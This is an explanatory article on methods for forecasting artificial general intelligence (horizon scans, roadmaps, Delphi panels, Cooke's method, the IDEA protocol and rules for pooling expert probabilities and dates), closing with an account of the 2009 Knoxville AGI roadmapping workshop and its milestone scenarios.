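# Horizon scanning and expert roadmaps for artificial general intelligence

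## What horizon scans, roadmaps and expert panels are

Horizon scans, technology roadmaps and expert panels are organised ways of asking experts what may happen in their field. Planners use them in fields as different as chipmaking and nature conservation. Since the 1960s people have also applied them to artificial intelligence, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The procedures differ in who takes part, whether participants see each other's answers, and whether the result is a ranked list, a chart of steps, a probability, a date or a story.

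### The methods and their products

A *horizon scan* is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, followed by expert sorting and ranking. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scans, which look for issues nobody has listed yet, from issue-centred scans, which look for further signs that a known issue is emerging. Scans usually produce a shortlist. For Antarctic research, 75 representatives at a workshop cut about 1,000 submitted questions to 80. Participants in an annual scan of threats and opportunities in global conservation choose 15 issues for their novelty, plausibility and possible impact, so an issue can be included without being judged probable.

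A *technology roadmap* starts with a goal and works out the steps to reach it from today's technology. Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, set out a procedure for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A team names a need, sets the performance targets that any solution must meet "by certain time frames", lists the technologies that could meet them and recommends which to pursue. Where uncertainty is high, the team may pursue several paths at once. Garcia and Bray modelled the procedure on the American semiconductor industry. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes how the industry's firms agreed on shared targets, milestones and a research path in a process that culminated in a 1992 workshop. The firms could do this more easily because they already knew what counted as a better chip.

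*Expert elicitation* is the general name for obtaining judgements, usually probabilities or dates, from experts by a fixed procedure. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010), in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, recommend it for subjects "where there is insufficient knowledge" and treat the result as a temporary summary that people can act on until research replaces it. If the experts can put numbers on their uncertainty, the result is a probability distribution. If they cannot, the organisers may ask them only to compare several possible developments on a verbal scale. A fixed procedure makes the judgements easier to inspect, but there is little evidence that any particular procedure makes them better. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of empirical support for recommendations on almost every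 choice of method.

The simplest kind of elicitation is a *survey*, in which many people answer the same questions separately. Analysts then report the spread of answers and usually a median probability or date. In a *Delphi panel*, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), suggests 12 to 16 panel members and three to six months. The Delphi process it describes ends with a set of priority issues and a record of where members agreed and disagreed. Other panels use the same process to produce dates or probabilities. Some organisers question the same group of forecasters repeatedly, which lets them see how opinion changes.

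A *scenario* is a written account of how events might unfold. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), where HLAI means human-level AI, scenario writing began at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1960s, and the oil company Shell made it a standard part of corporate planning. A traditional exercise produces between two and eight scenarios, and the writers don't have to say which is most likely.

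### Why forecasts of AGI lean on judgement

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can yet score forecasters on AGI, because it is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check each day's forecast the next day, and after some years have thousands of cases to learn from. Language models largely drafted the review, which RAND published, and the authors checked it.

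Extending past trends is the obvious alternative, and it works tolerably well for some quantities. The computing power that developers use to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. But a forecaster who wants a date for AGI from that curve must also decide how much computing power AGI would take, and no measurement gives that figure. Some models use an estimate of the brain's computing capacity, but those estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and the step from brain-sized computation to AGI is an assumption. The forecast therefore still depends on judgement. GO-Science raises the more general concern that trend models rest on a fixed view of how a system works and grow less reliable as the world changes.

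Experts also disagree about how to reach AGI. According to Sarma and colleagues, some expect today's methods, with more computing power and modest improvements, to get there in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others think that deep learning, which uses the layered neural networks behind current AI, needs important additions first, and they tend to predict the mid-2030s or 2040s. A more sceptical group expects AGI to require a fundamentally different approach and to arrive in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has argued that language models that generate text piece by piece cannot reach AGI because they have no model of the world and cannot plan.

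When experts are split into camps, the median of their forecasts can be a date that no camp believes in, and two experts may name the same year for incompatible reasons. A workshop exposes the disagreement but may not settle it. Gruetzemacher and Paradice report that 13 specialists in human-level AI who met in 2009 to draw a common roadmap tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own research. Delphi panels and scenarios at least record the participants' reasons.

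None of this shows that experts forecast well. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of AI timelines and could not tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts. The case for asking experts is weaker than it first looks, and rests on their relevant knowledge and the lack of a better source.

### Capability, use and effect

Suppose a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues use this pair to show that forecasts which seem to clash may both be right. They separate three targets:

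- **Capability:** the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** the point at which widely used products or workplaces incorporate that ability.
- **Societal effect:** the point at which AI measurably changes productivity, employment, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

Long gaps can separate a technology's invention, its adoption and its effect on the economy. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but the number of users is weak evidence of how much a tool has changed people's work. A sufficiently able AI might also help with its own adoption, in which case the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Forecasters who agree on when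 an AI capability will first appear in the laboratory can therefore differ by decades on when it will affect the economy.

The target to watch depends on the decision being made. A dangerous ability in cyberattack or biology can do harm before many people have access to it, so a security agency needs forecasts of the first target. An education ministry can track the third instead. Most published AGI forecasts are about capability, but readers often mistake them for forecasts of upheaval.

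### How the threshold changes the question

Even when forecasts concern only capability, "when will AGI arrive?" means different things under different definitions. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outdo people at "most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". If manual work is included, the forecast is partly about robots. In a survey of experts published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person would. Their definition counts professions regardless of their economic value and compares the machine with a typical person.

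A large 2023 survey of AI researchers also used the name HLMI, but for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2047. A single task that machines couldn't do better than humans would delay HLMI in this sense, but not in Müller and Bostrom's. Wording alone can move survey answers by decades. Other definitions are based on societal effect rather than ability. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

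The word "most" causes trouble partly because AI improves unevenly. A system may write expert-level code but fail at simple physical reasoning. One that beats people in 80% of domains could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to replace the single threshold with a scale, scoring systems on ten areas of human cognition such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

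Forecasting platforms deal with vagueness by fixing in advance the rule for settling a question, which is called *resolution*. On Metaculus, where thousands of people post forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus's rules set a lower bar for AGI than many common definitions do, so its date is earlier than the researchers' 2047 partly because the two groups were asked different questions.

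By September 2026, people disagreed about whether AI had reached the threshold for AGI. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. Naming a test would not have settled the dispute by itself, because scores can depend on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A forecast question that used this benchmark would have needed to specify both the software and the score.

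### Tests of a good exercise

*Accuracy* is how close a forecast comes to what happens. For a date, the error can be measured in years. For probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is easier to achieve than accuracy. If seven of ten questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, without distinguishing between the questions. Someone who gives 90% to the seven and 10% to the three gets a better score of 0.01, but is slightly miscalibrated because the events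 rated at 90% happened every time.

Both measures need many questions with known outcomes, because a single outcome can't prove a forecast such as "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" wrong. Researchers can test the same forecasters on nearer-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

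An exercise has good *coverage* if it picked up the developments that turned out to matter. This test suits horizon scans, which "do not aim to predict the future", according to *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, from the UK civil service's Government Analysis Function. William Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 conservation issues that their scan had chosen in 2009. Five had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect. The early notice was useful, because 77% of the conservation organisations that answered a survey in 2010 had not heard of microplastics as an issue. Wintle and colleagues say that reviewers also need to look for issues that a scan missed and that later proved important.

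*Usefulness* to decision-makers is the hardest to establish. Policies draw on many sources and seldom credit them, and GO-Science observes that the benefit may be that someone quietly dropped a bad idea. In one clear case, an Australian scanning system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all such equipment on arrival. The warning was useful because officials could act on it. A minister who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance, so Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions, which ask how the forecast would change if the government adopted the policy.

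Acting on a forecast can also change whether it comes true. Moore's Law started as an observation about the growth in the number of components on a chip. The semiconductor industry then built its roadmaps around it, and firms worked to keep pace for fear of falling behind. The forecast held up partly because of this, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of a disaster, on the other hand, will look wrong if it prompts a government to prevent the disaster.

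### Judging a roadmap without dates

The 2009 workshop shows that these tests can give different results. Its organisers wanted milestones along "an agreed upon path" to human-level AI. They ended up with seven groups of tasks, from learning video games to holding ordinary human jobs, arranged on a grid of cognitive development. Gruetzemacher and Paradice regard the result as a loose map that does not show which steps depend on others.

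The map gives no dates or probabilities, so it cannot be scored on timing or calibration. By Garcia and Bray's standard it is hardly a roadmap, because it has neither time frames nor a recommended path. Readers can still check whether it covers the abilities that later proved important, and whether AI has reached them. Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged in 2019 that up to half of the milestones were arguably complete. That judgment is open to dispute because the map has no rule for deciding when a milestone has been reached, and completing half the milestones does not necessarily mean that AI is halfway to AGI.

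An undated list of tasks can help a researcher looking for the next thing to test, but it is of almost no use to an official who must decide whether to prepare this year or in ten years. The planners who followed up the Antarctic scan had such officials in mind, so they asked how long each needed technology would take to develop and what it would cost. National Antarctic programmes have since used the results to set goals and direct investment.

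## How separate judgements are combined into one forecast

A panel that produces probabilities or dates must combine its experts' answers into one forecast, using an *aggregation rule*. Changing the rule can move the published forecast as much as a real change in the experts' opinions. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will reach an agreed milestone by 2035 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%. Common rules give forecasts ranging from 20% to 35%.

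### Rules for a single probability

The *mean* of the five answers is 35%. Statisticians call this a linear pool, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where each p is an expert's probability and the weights w add up to 1. Here every weight is one fifth. The *median* is the middle answer, 20%. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the highest and lowest answers before averaging, which gives about 27%.

Two other rules use odds. A probability p is equivalent to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. The *geometric mean of odds* is the nth root of the product of the n experts' odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that this amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. To *extremise* the result, the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, which moves the forecast further from 50%.

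| Rule | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 90) ÷ 5 | 35% |
| Median | middle answer | 20% |
| Trimmed mean | (10 + 20 + 50) ÷ 3 | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | fifth root of (1/19 × 1/9 × 1/4 × 1 × 9) = odds of 0.42 | 30% |
| Extremised, exponent 1.5 | 0.42 to the power 1.5 = odds of 0.27 | 21% |

A planner who prepares for anything with at least a 25% chance would prepare if given the mean, the trimmed mean or the geometric mean of odds, but not if given the median or the extremised forecast.

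The rules also react differently to a single extreme answer. If the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 5%, the mean drops by one percentage point, the median and trimmed mean do not change, and the geometric mean of odds falls from 30% to 16%. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other four answers. This sensitivity is a serious drawback if people choose very small numbers casually.

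### What each rule assumes about disagreement

The right pooling rule depends on why the experts differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out the conditions under which various formulas give the correct probability. The mean is correct when the answers describe alternative cases and only one case is real. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of a yes is 30% for the English city and 80% for the other, the combined probability is 55%. Forecasts of AGI partly fit this pattern, because some experts assume that today's methods will suffice and others assume that they won't. An average is then reasonable, provided its weights reflect how likely each assumption is to be right.

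Averaging gives the wrong answer when experts hold separate pieces of evidence about the same case. Suppose one system is given an image and another only the accompanying text, and each raises its probability that a claim is true from 50% to 80%. If the image and text are independent given whether the claim is true, the combined probability is 94%, because each adds support that the other lacks. The rule here is to multiply the odds without taking a root.

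That rule gives 1.3% for the five experts if they all started from 50%. If they started from a different probability, the analyst must adjust the calculation to count it only once, because every expert's answer already includes it. If all five had started from 20%, the same answers would combine to 77%, because the expert who says 20% would have found no evidence either way, and those who say 50% and 90% would have found a good deal in favour. This rule is hard to use for AGI because nobody knows the right starting point for a milestone that AI has never reached.

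The geometric mean of odds suits experts who have all seen the same evidence, because it counts that evidence only once. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. In most real panels, the experts share only some of their evidence, which is the argument for extremising, or moving the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports earlier proofs that the linear pool is, on average, not extreme enough. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models experts with different information and finds that a small amount of extremising is more likely to help than to hurt. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

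The exponent is hard to choose for AGI forecasts. Tournament organisers can pick one that would have worked on hundreds of settled questions, but AGI forecasters have no such record. If the experts are overconfident, the correction should go in the opposite direction, with a smaller exponent. Extremising also treats 50% as neutral, which is why it lowers the example from 30% to 21%. But if most people would have put an event at 5% before looking at any evidence, a pooled forecast of 30% is a sign that the evidence favours it, and there is no obvious reason to lower the forecast.

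Analysts use the median and the trimmed mean, which don't rest on a model of evidence of this kind, to protect against careless, mistaken or strategic answers. They work if extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights. In the example, trimming removes the 90% answer. The expert who gave it may have misread the question or know something the others don't.

### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, replaces equal weights with weights based on each expert's performance on a test. Before giving their forecasts, the experts answer questions from their own field to which only the analyst knows the answers. They usually state a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity. These three numbers divide the possible values into four bins, and if an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

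The calibration score measures how surprising the actual pattern would be if the expert were calibrated. With N test questions, and a share sₖ of the true answers in bin k, which should hold a share pₖ, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

and looks up the probability that a calibrated expert would do this badly by chance, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. On 20 questions, an expert whose answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 into the four bins scores 1. An expert with a pattern of 3, 7, 7 and 3 scores about 0.10, and one with 5, 5, 5 and 5, for whom half the true values fell outside a range meant to hold 90% of them, scores about 0.0001.

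Calibration alone would reward people who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, but is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the same test questions.

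Suppose only two of the five experts pass. One says 10% and has a calibration score of 0.4 and an information score of 1. The other says 50% and has a calibration score of 0.1 and an information score of 2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.4 and 0.2, so their weights are two thirds and one third, and the forecast is 23%. If the expert who says 90% had the first set of scores instead, the forecast would be 77%. Because calibration scores vary much more than information scores, the method often gives nearly all the weight to one or two people.

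Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether luck alone explained the differences between experts. For each of 49 studies, they shuffled the answers among the panel members 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration would have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no real differences in skill between members.

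Cooke and his co-authors tested performance weights on the same 49 studies, setting the weights with 80% of each study's test questions and scoring the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies. The advantage came from narrower forecasts, since average calibration was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. The comparison used the method's own score, which is calibration times information. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that using this score may have favoured Cooke's method in an earlier comparison, where it beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

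### Forecasts of dates

A forecast of when an event will happen is a curve giving the probability that it will have happened by each year. Few experts will draw the whole curve, so organisers ask for a few points on it, such as the years by which the expert sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 50 years. An analyst then picks a family of curves with about two adjustable parameters and finds the curve closest to the answers, usually by minimising the squared differences between them.

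The choice of a family of curves can matter a great deal where the expert gave no answer. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 20. A Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of parts, reaches 90% after 48 years if it passes exactly through both points. A log-normal curve through the same points reaches 90% after 80 years. The difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve, and critics of some surveys of AI researchers have disputed such choices.

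Once every expert has a curve, the analyst can average the probabilities year by year and find the year when the average passes 50%. Many reports instead publish the median of the experts' median years. In the example, suppose the expert who gives 20% by 2035 has a median year of 2050, and the two more sceptical experts have later ones. The published forecast is then 2050. An official who sees only that date will not learn that the panel's average probability for 2035 is 35%, or that one member gives 90%.

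Averaging the experts' percentiles causes a different problem. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range runs from 0 to 1 and another whose range runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's range but covers values both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities instead spreads the forecast over both ranges. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distributions was close to 200.

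Over 570 such estimates, the error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times that from taking the median of the equally weighted distributions, and 1.65 times that from taking the median of the performance-weighted ones. The ratio of these figures suggests that performance weights improved on equal weights by a factor of only about 1.13. Most of the gain came from asking experts for full ranges and pooling those instead of averaging medians, which an organiser can do without test questions.

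Extremising every year of a pooled curve leaves the median year unchanged, because the odds at the median are 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. But it makes early and late dates less likely, so the panel appears more certain about when the event will happen.

A simple identity shows how much information a list of medians discards. If Y is the date and an analyst picks one expert at random, then

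Var(Y) = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

Suppose one expert expects the milestone in 2035 with a standard deviation of 5 years, and another expects it in 2055 with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means each lie 10 years from the joint mean of 2045, which adds 100. The combined forecast therefore has a variance of 225, or a standard deviation of 15 years. More than half of that variance comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which the two central dates don't show. In a real panel of AI experts, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them contributed almost equally.

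The medians of a set of probabilities also may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians add up to 90%. Murphy's team reports medians for most questions but uses means for scenarios like these, because the means add up to 100%.

### When averaging helps

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The mean forecast's score is lower than the experts' average score by exactly the variance of their answers, which is 0.10 in the example. If AI reaches the milestone by 2035, the five experts score 0.52 on average and their mean forecast scores 0.42. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.22 and 0.12. Whenever the experts' answers differ, the mean forecast is guaranteed to score better than a randomly chosen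 expert would on average, but some experts may still beat it. The expert who says 90% scores 0.01 if the milestone arrives, compared with 0.42 for the mean forecast.

Whether the average comes close to the truth depends on how the errors are related. Suppose each expert's error has a private part, independent of everyone else's, and a part that all of them share. Private errors partly cancel in an average and the shared error doesn't. With n experts,

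expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (private variance)/n.

If experts forecasting a date have private errors with a standard deviation of 10 years and share an error of 8 years, one expert's typical error is 12.8 years. Averaging five experts' forecasts reduces it to 9.2 years, and averaging 12 reduces it to 8.5, but the average of a thousand would still be off by 8 years. If the errors were entirely private, averaging five forecasts would reduce the typical error from 10 years to 4.5, and adding more experts would keep reducing it.

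The formula fits what researchers have found about panel size. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that simulations and experiments support using panels of 5 to 12. Smaller panels are sensitive to outliers, and each member beyond the twelfth adds very little. They advise organisers to recruit for variety in knowledge, age and experience. This might reduce the shared error, which would remain if organisers only added more people with the same training.

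AI experts can make the same mistakes because they read the same papers and follow the same benchmarks. For example, they may all misjudge how much companies will invest. A narrow spread of forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are right.

Performance weights don't solve the problem either. Calleo describes a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts scored below 0.001 for calibration. Many of the test questions asked about the same kinds of event in different regions, so a single worldwide surge could have made all the experts wrong at once. The standard method still gave one expert 98% of the weight, because weights must add up to 1 even when every expert does badly. After Calleo corrected for the link between questions, that expert's score rose to only 0.047, and the panel still looked badly calibrated.

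### Formula or discussion

The alternative to a formula is to have the experts talk until they agree. In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, members first give private judgements, then discuss them and settle on one distribution for the group. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that no formula can detect. Suppose the expert who says 90% has been counting a system that passes a written exam, while the others require one that can do the job. On learning this, the expert drops to 40%, and the mean falls from 35% to 25%. The risk is that confident or senior members sway the others, so that the group adopts their errors. Outsiders also can't check how a group reached its consensus.

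The IDEA protocol tries to get the benefit of discussion without the pressure to agree. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group.
2. Each member investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show members the results.
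4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the reasons and evidence.
5. Members give a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these by formula.

In the IDEA protocol, members estimating a probability give their lowest and highest plausible values before their best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the range. Like a Delphi panel, IDEA includes feedback and a second round, but its members discuss the question directly with each other. The protocol doesn't specify a formula for combining their estimates.

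In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011, funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. About 150 people took part, in groups of roughly ten. There were 155 questions, mostly on geopolitics, and nobody answered more than 96. Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion. People who posted more comments and shared more sources also scored better. The groups' answers were no more correlated after discussion than before, contrary to the usual worry that talking makes errors more alike.

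The study had no control group that simply answered twice, so a second look at the question might explain some or all of the improvement. Keen participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with. Discussion also made people more confident, but confidence, as measured by the width of a person's range, had no statistically significant relation to accuracy.

Very few studies compare the protocols directly. Hanea, Hemming and Nane knew of no well-powered experiment comparing Cooke's method, IDEA and SHELF. In one small study they mention, three experts using SHELF reached a group judgement that was better than any of their initial estimates. For a panel on AGI, the case for including discussion rests more on how it can reveal different readings of the question than on proof that it makes forecasts more accurate.

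### Weighting people who forecast AGI

Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real one, because its weights are based on the assumption that skill carries over from one to the other. For AGI, the obvious test questions are short-term ones about AI, which may not resemble the AGI question closely enough.

Even good short-term questions would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. If AI progress speeds up, scores on 20 benchmarks may all rise faster than an expert expected, and the usual calculation will count one misjudgement as 20. In Calleo's simulations, linked questions led the standard score to reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more evidence than about 15 independent ones. The experts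 given the most weight might therefore be those who happened to guess the recent pace of progress.

Some studies have given more weight to experts who rate themselves highly, are rated highly by the other experts, or are often cited by other researchers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane advise against all three methods, because neither credentials nor peer recommendations have been found to indicate how well people judge under uncertainty.

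A more promising substitute is a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. In the IDEA tournament, the organisers put the best performers from one year into a "super-group" for the next. This group did better than the others, though not by a statistically significant margin. *Superforecasters* are chosen similarly, on a larger scale. Most of the superforecasters in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of the IARPA tournament. Their record, too, comes from questions that were mostly resolved within a year.

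Murphy and colleagues also compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group systematically expected faster AI progress than the other, so giving more weight to the better forecasters would probably have changed the public's forecast very little.

Equal weights are the usual fallback, but they make the forecast depend on how many experts the organiser invites from each school of thought. Suppose the experts who say 50% and 90% believe that today's methods will lead to the milestone, and the other three believe that they won't. The average is 70% in the first camp and about 12% in the second. The overall mean is 35% because the sceptics make up three fifths of the panel, and it would have been higher with two experts from each camp. When the camps are this far apart, an organiser can publish a separate forecast for each and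 let readers decide how much to trust them.

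## Workshops that drew maps towards AGI

Members of a roadmapping workshop must agree on where research stands, what it is aiming for and which achievements lie in between, whereas an aggregation rule can only pool answers to a question that the experts have already accepted. As of 2019, Gruetzemacher and Paradice knew of only one systematic attempt to draw such a roadmap for AGI, a weekend workshop in October 2009 at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville.

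### The Knoxville workshop

The organisers were Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente, and Itamar Arel, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee. Both thought AGI might be close. At a conference that year, Arel asked the audience who expected it within ten years, and about a fifth raised their hands. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Arel was surprised there were so few. It also reported that Goertzel, in his own talk, recalled promising in 2006 a "positive singularity" within ten years if people really tried, and said he now had seven years left.

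*funding sought for Human-Level AI Roadmapping workshop at U. Tennessee Knoxville* (Goertzel, 2009), an email to a possible donor, proposes a two-day workshop for ten to twelve people, with no talks. Goertzel looked for private money because the US National Science Foundation would have wanted talks. Conference calls beforehand were meant to settle arguments about framing. The group would take its milestones from research on child development and keep them independent of any particular AGI design.

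Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* is a participant's account of the meeting, written a week later. The group first looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but a program hand-written for one purpose could not. The obvious candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. The participant reports the objections that the test sets the bar too high and that it tests the wrong thing, because the machine has to fool a judge as well as think.

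### A landscape instead of a road

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) admit in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, the article that came out of the workshop, that the group began with neither a clear starting point nor an agreed goal. As the goal, they adopted the AI researcher Nils Nilsson's threshold, at which machines could automate most of the tasks that people do for pay. The starting point was harder because each approach to AGI assumed a different one, so the group used a newborn child instead of the state of AI in 2009. The map therefore runs from birth to adulthood and does not show where AI stood at the time.

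The vertical axis follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages. Up to age two, infants learn to perceive, reach, grasp and walk. From two to six, children acquire language and mental images but can't yet combine them logically. From six to adolescence, they learn basic logic and arithmetic, and after that they learn to reason deductively and think about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from Lev Vygotsky, who studied how other people shape a child's development. They are *internalisation*, in which speaking aloud turns into silent thought, the *zone of proximal development*, which covers what a child can do with help but not alone, and the *tools of intellectual adaptation* that a culture passes on, such as books and calculators.

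The horizontal axis has a weak basis. Vygotsky's ideas do not describe stages of development, since a child has a zone of proximal development at every age. A milestone's vertical position on the grid is therefore easier to interpret than its horizontal position.

Participants submitted their milestones before the meeting. Each was a *scenario*, which here means a set of tasks and the environment in which the AI must do them, not a story about the future. Adams and colleagues tied tasks to environments because a change of setting can change the problem. For example, teams that had built cars to cross a desert had to rethink much of their work for city driving. The table lists the seven scenarios and their levels, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice read them from the grid.

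| Scenario | What the AI must do | Level of development |
|---|---|---|
| Video-game learning | Learn games its developers have never seen, from the screen, the sound and a controller | All levels |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk, play ball and act out roles, as a robot or in a virtual world | Lower middle |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as film, or put a film into words | Lower middle to high |
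| Reading | Work through the primary-school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Middle to high |
| School | Keep up with a real high-school class and get on with the people in it | Middle to high |
| Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | High |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do most of the tasks that people do for pay | Highest |

The Wozniak test is named after Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot must knock or ring at the front door, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The participant who proposed the test argued that there would be no point in cheating by programming the robot by hand for every kitchen, since building a coffee-maker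 into it would be cheaper.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and emotion, and suggested a way to judge progress. An AI that did well in a quarter of the areas, across several scenarios, would show "interesting" progress, one that managed half would show very substantial progress, and one that managed 90% would have almost reached AGI. They did not claim that this measure was precise, and they saw that a developer could defeat it by bundling many narrow programs, one for each task.

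### Why the group could not agree on a route

The participants' designs for AGI started with different abilities. According to Adams and colleagues, researchers who worked on deep learning, or on robots that develop as infants do, often assumed that a system should perceive and move before it used language. Those who worked with formal logic found it more natural to begin with language and inference and add perception later. Adams and colleagues left the competences unordered because an order would bias the map "toward particular AGI approaches". They preferred a map to a competition for the same reason, since a competition's organisers would have had to decide which tasks came first.

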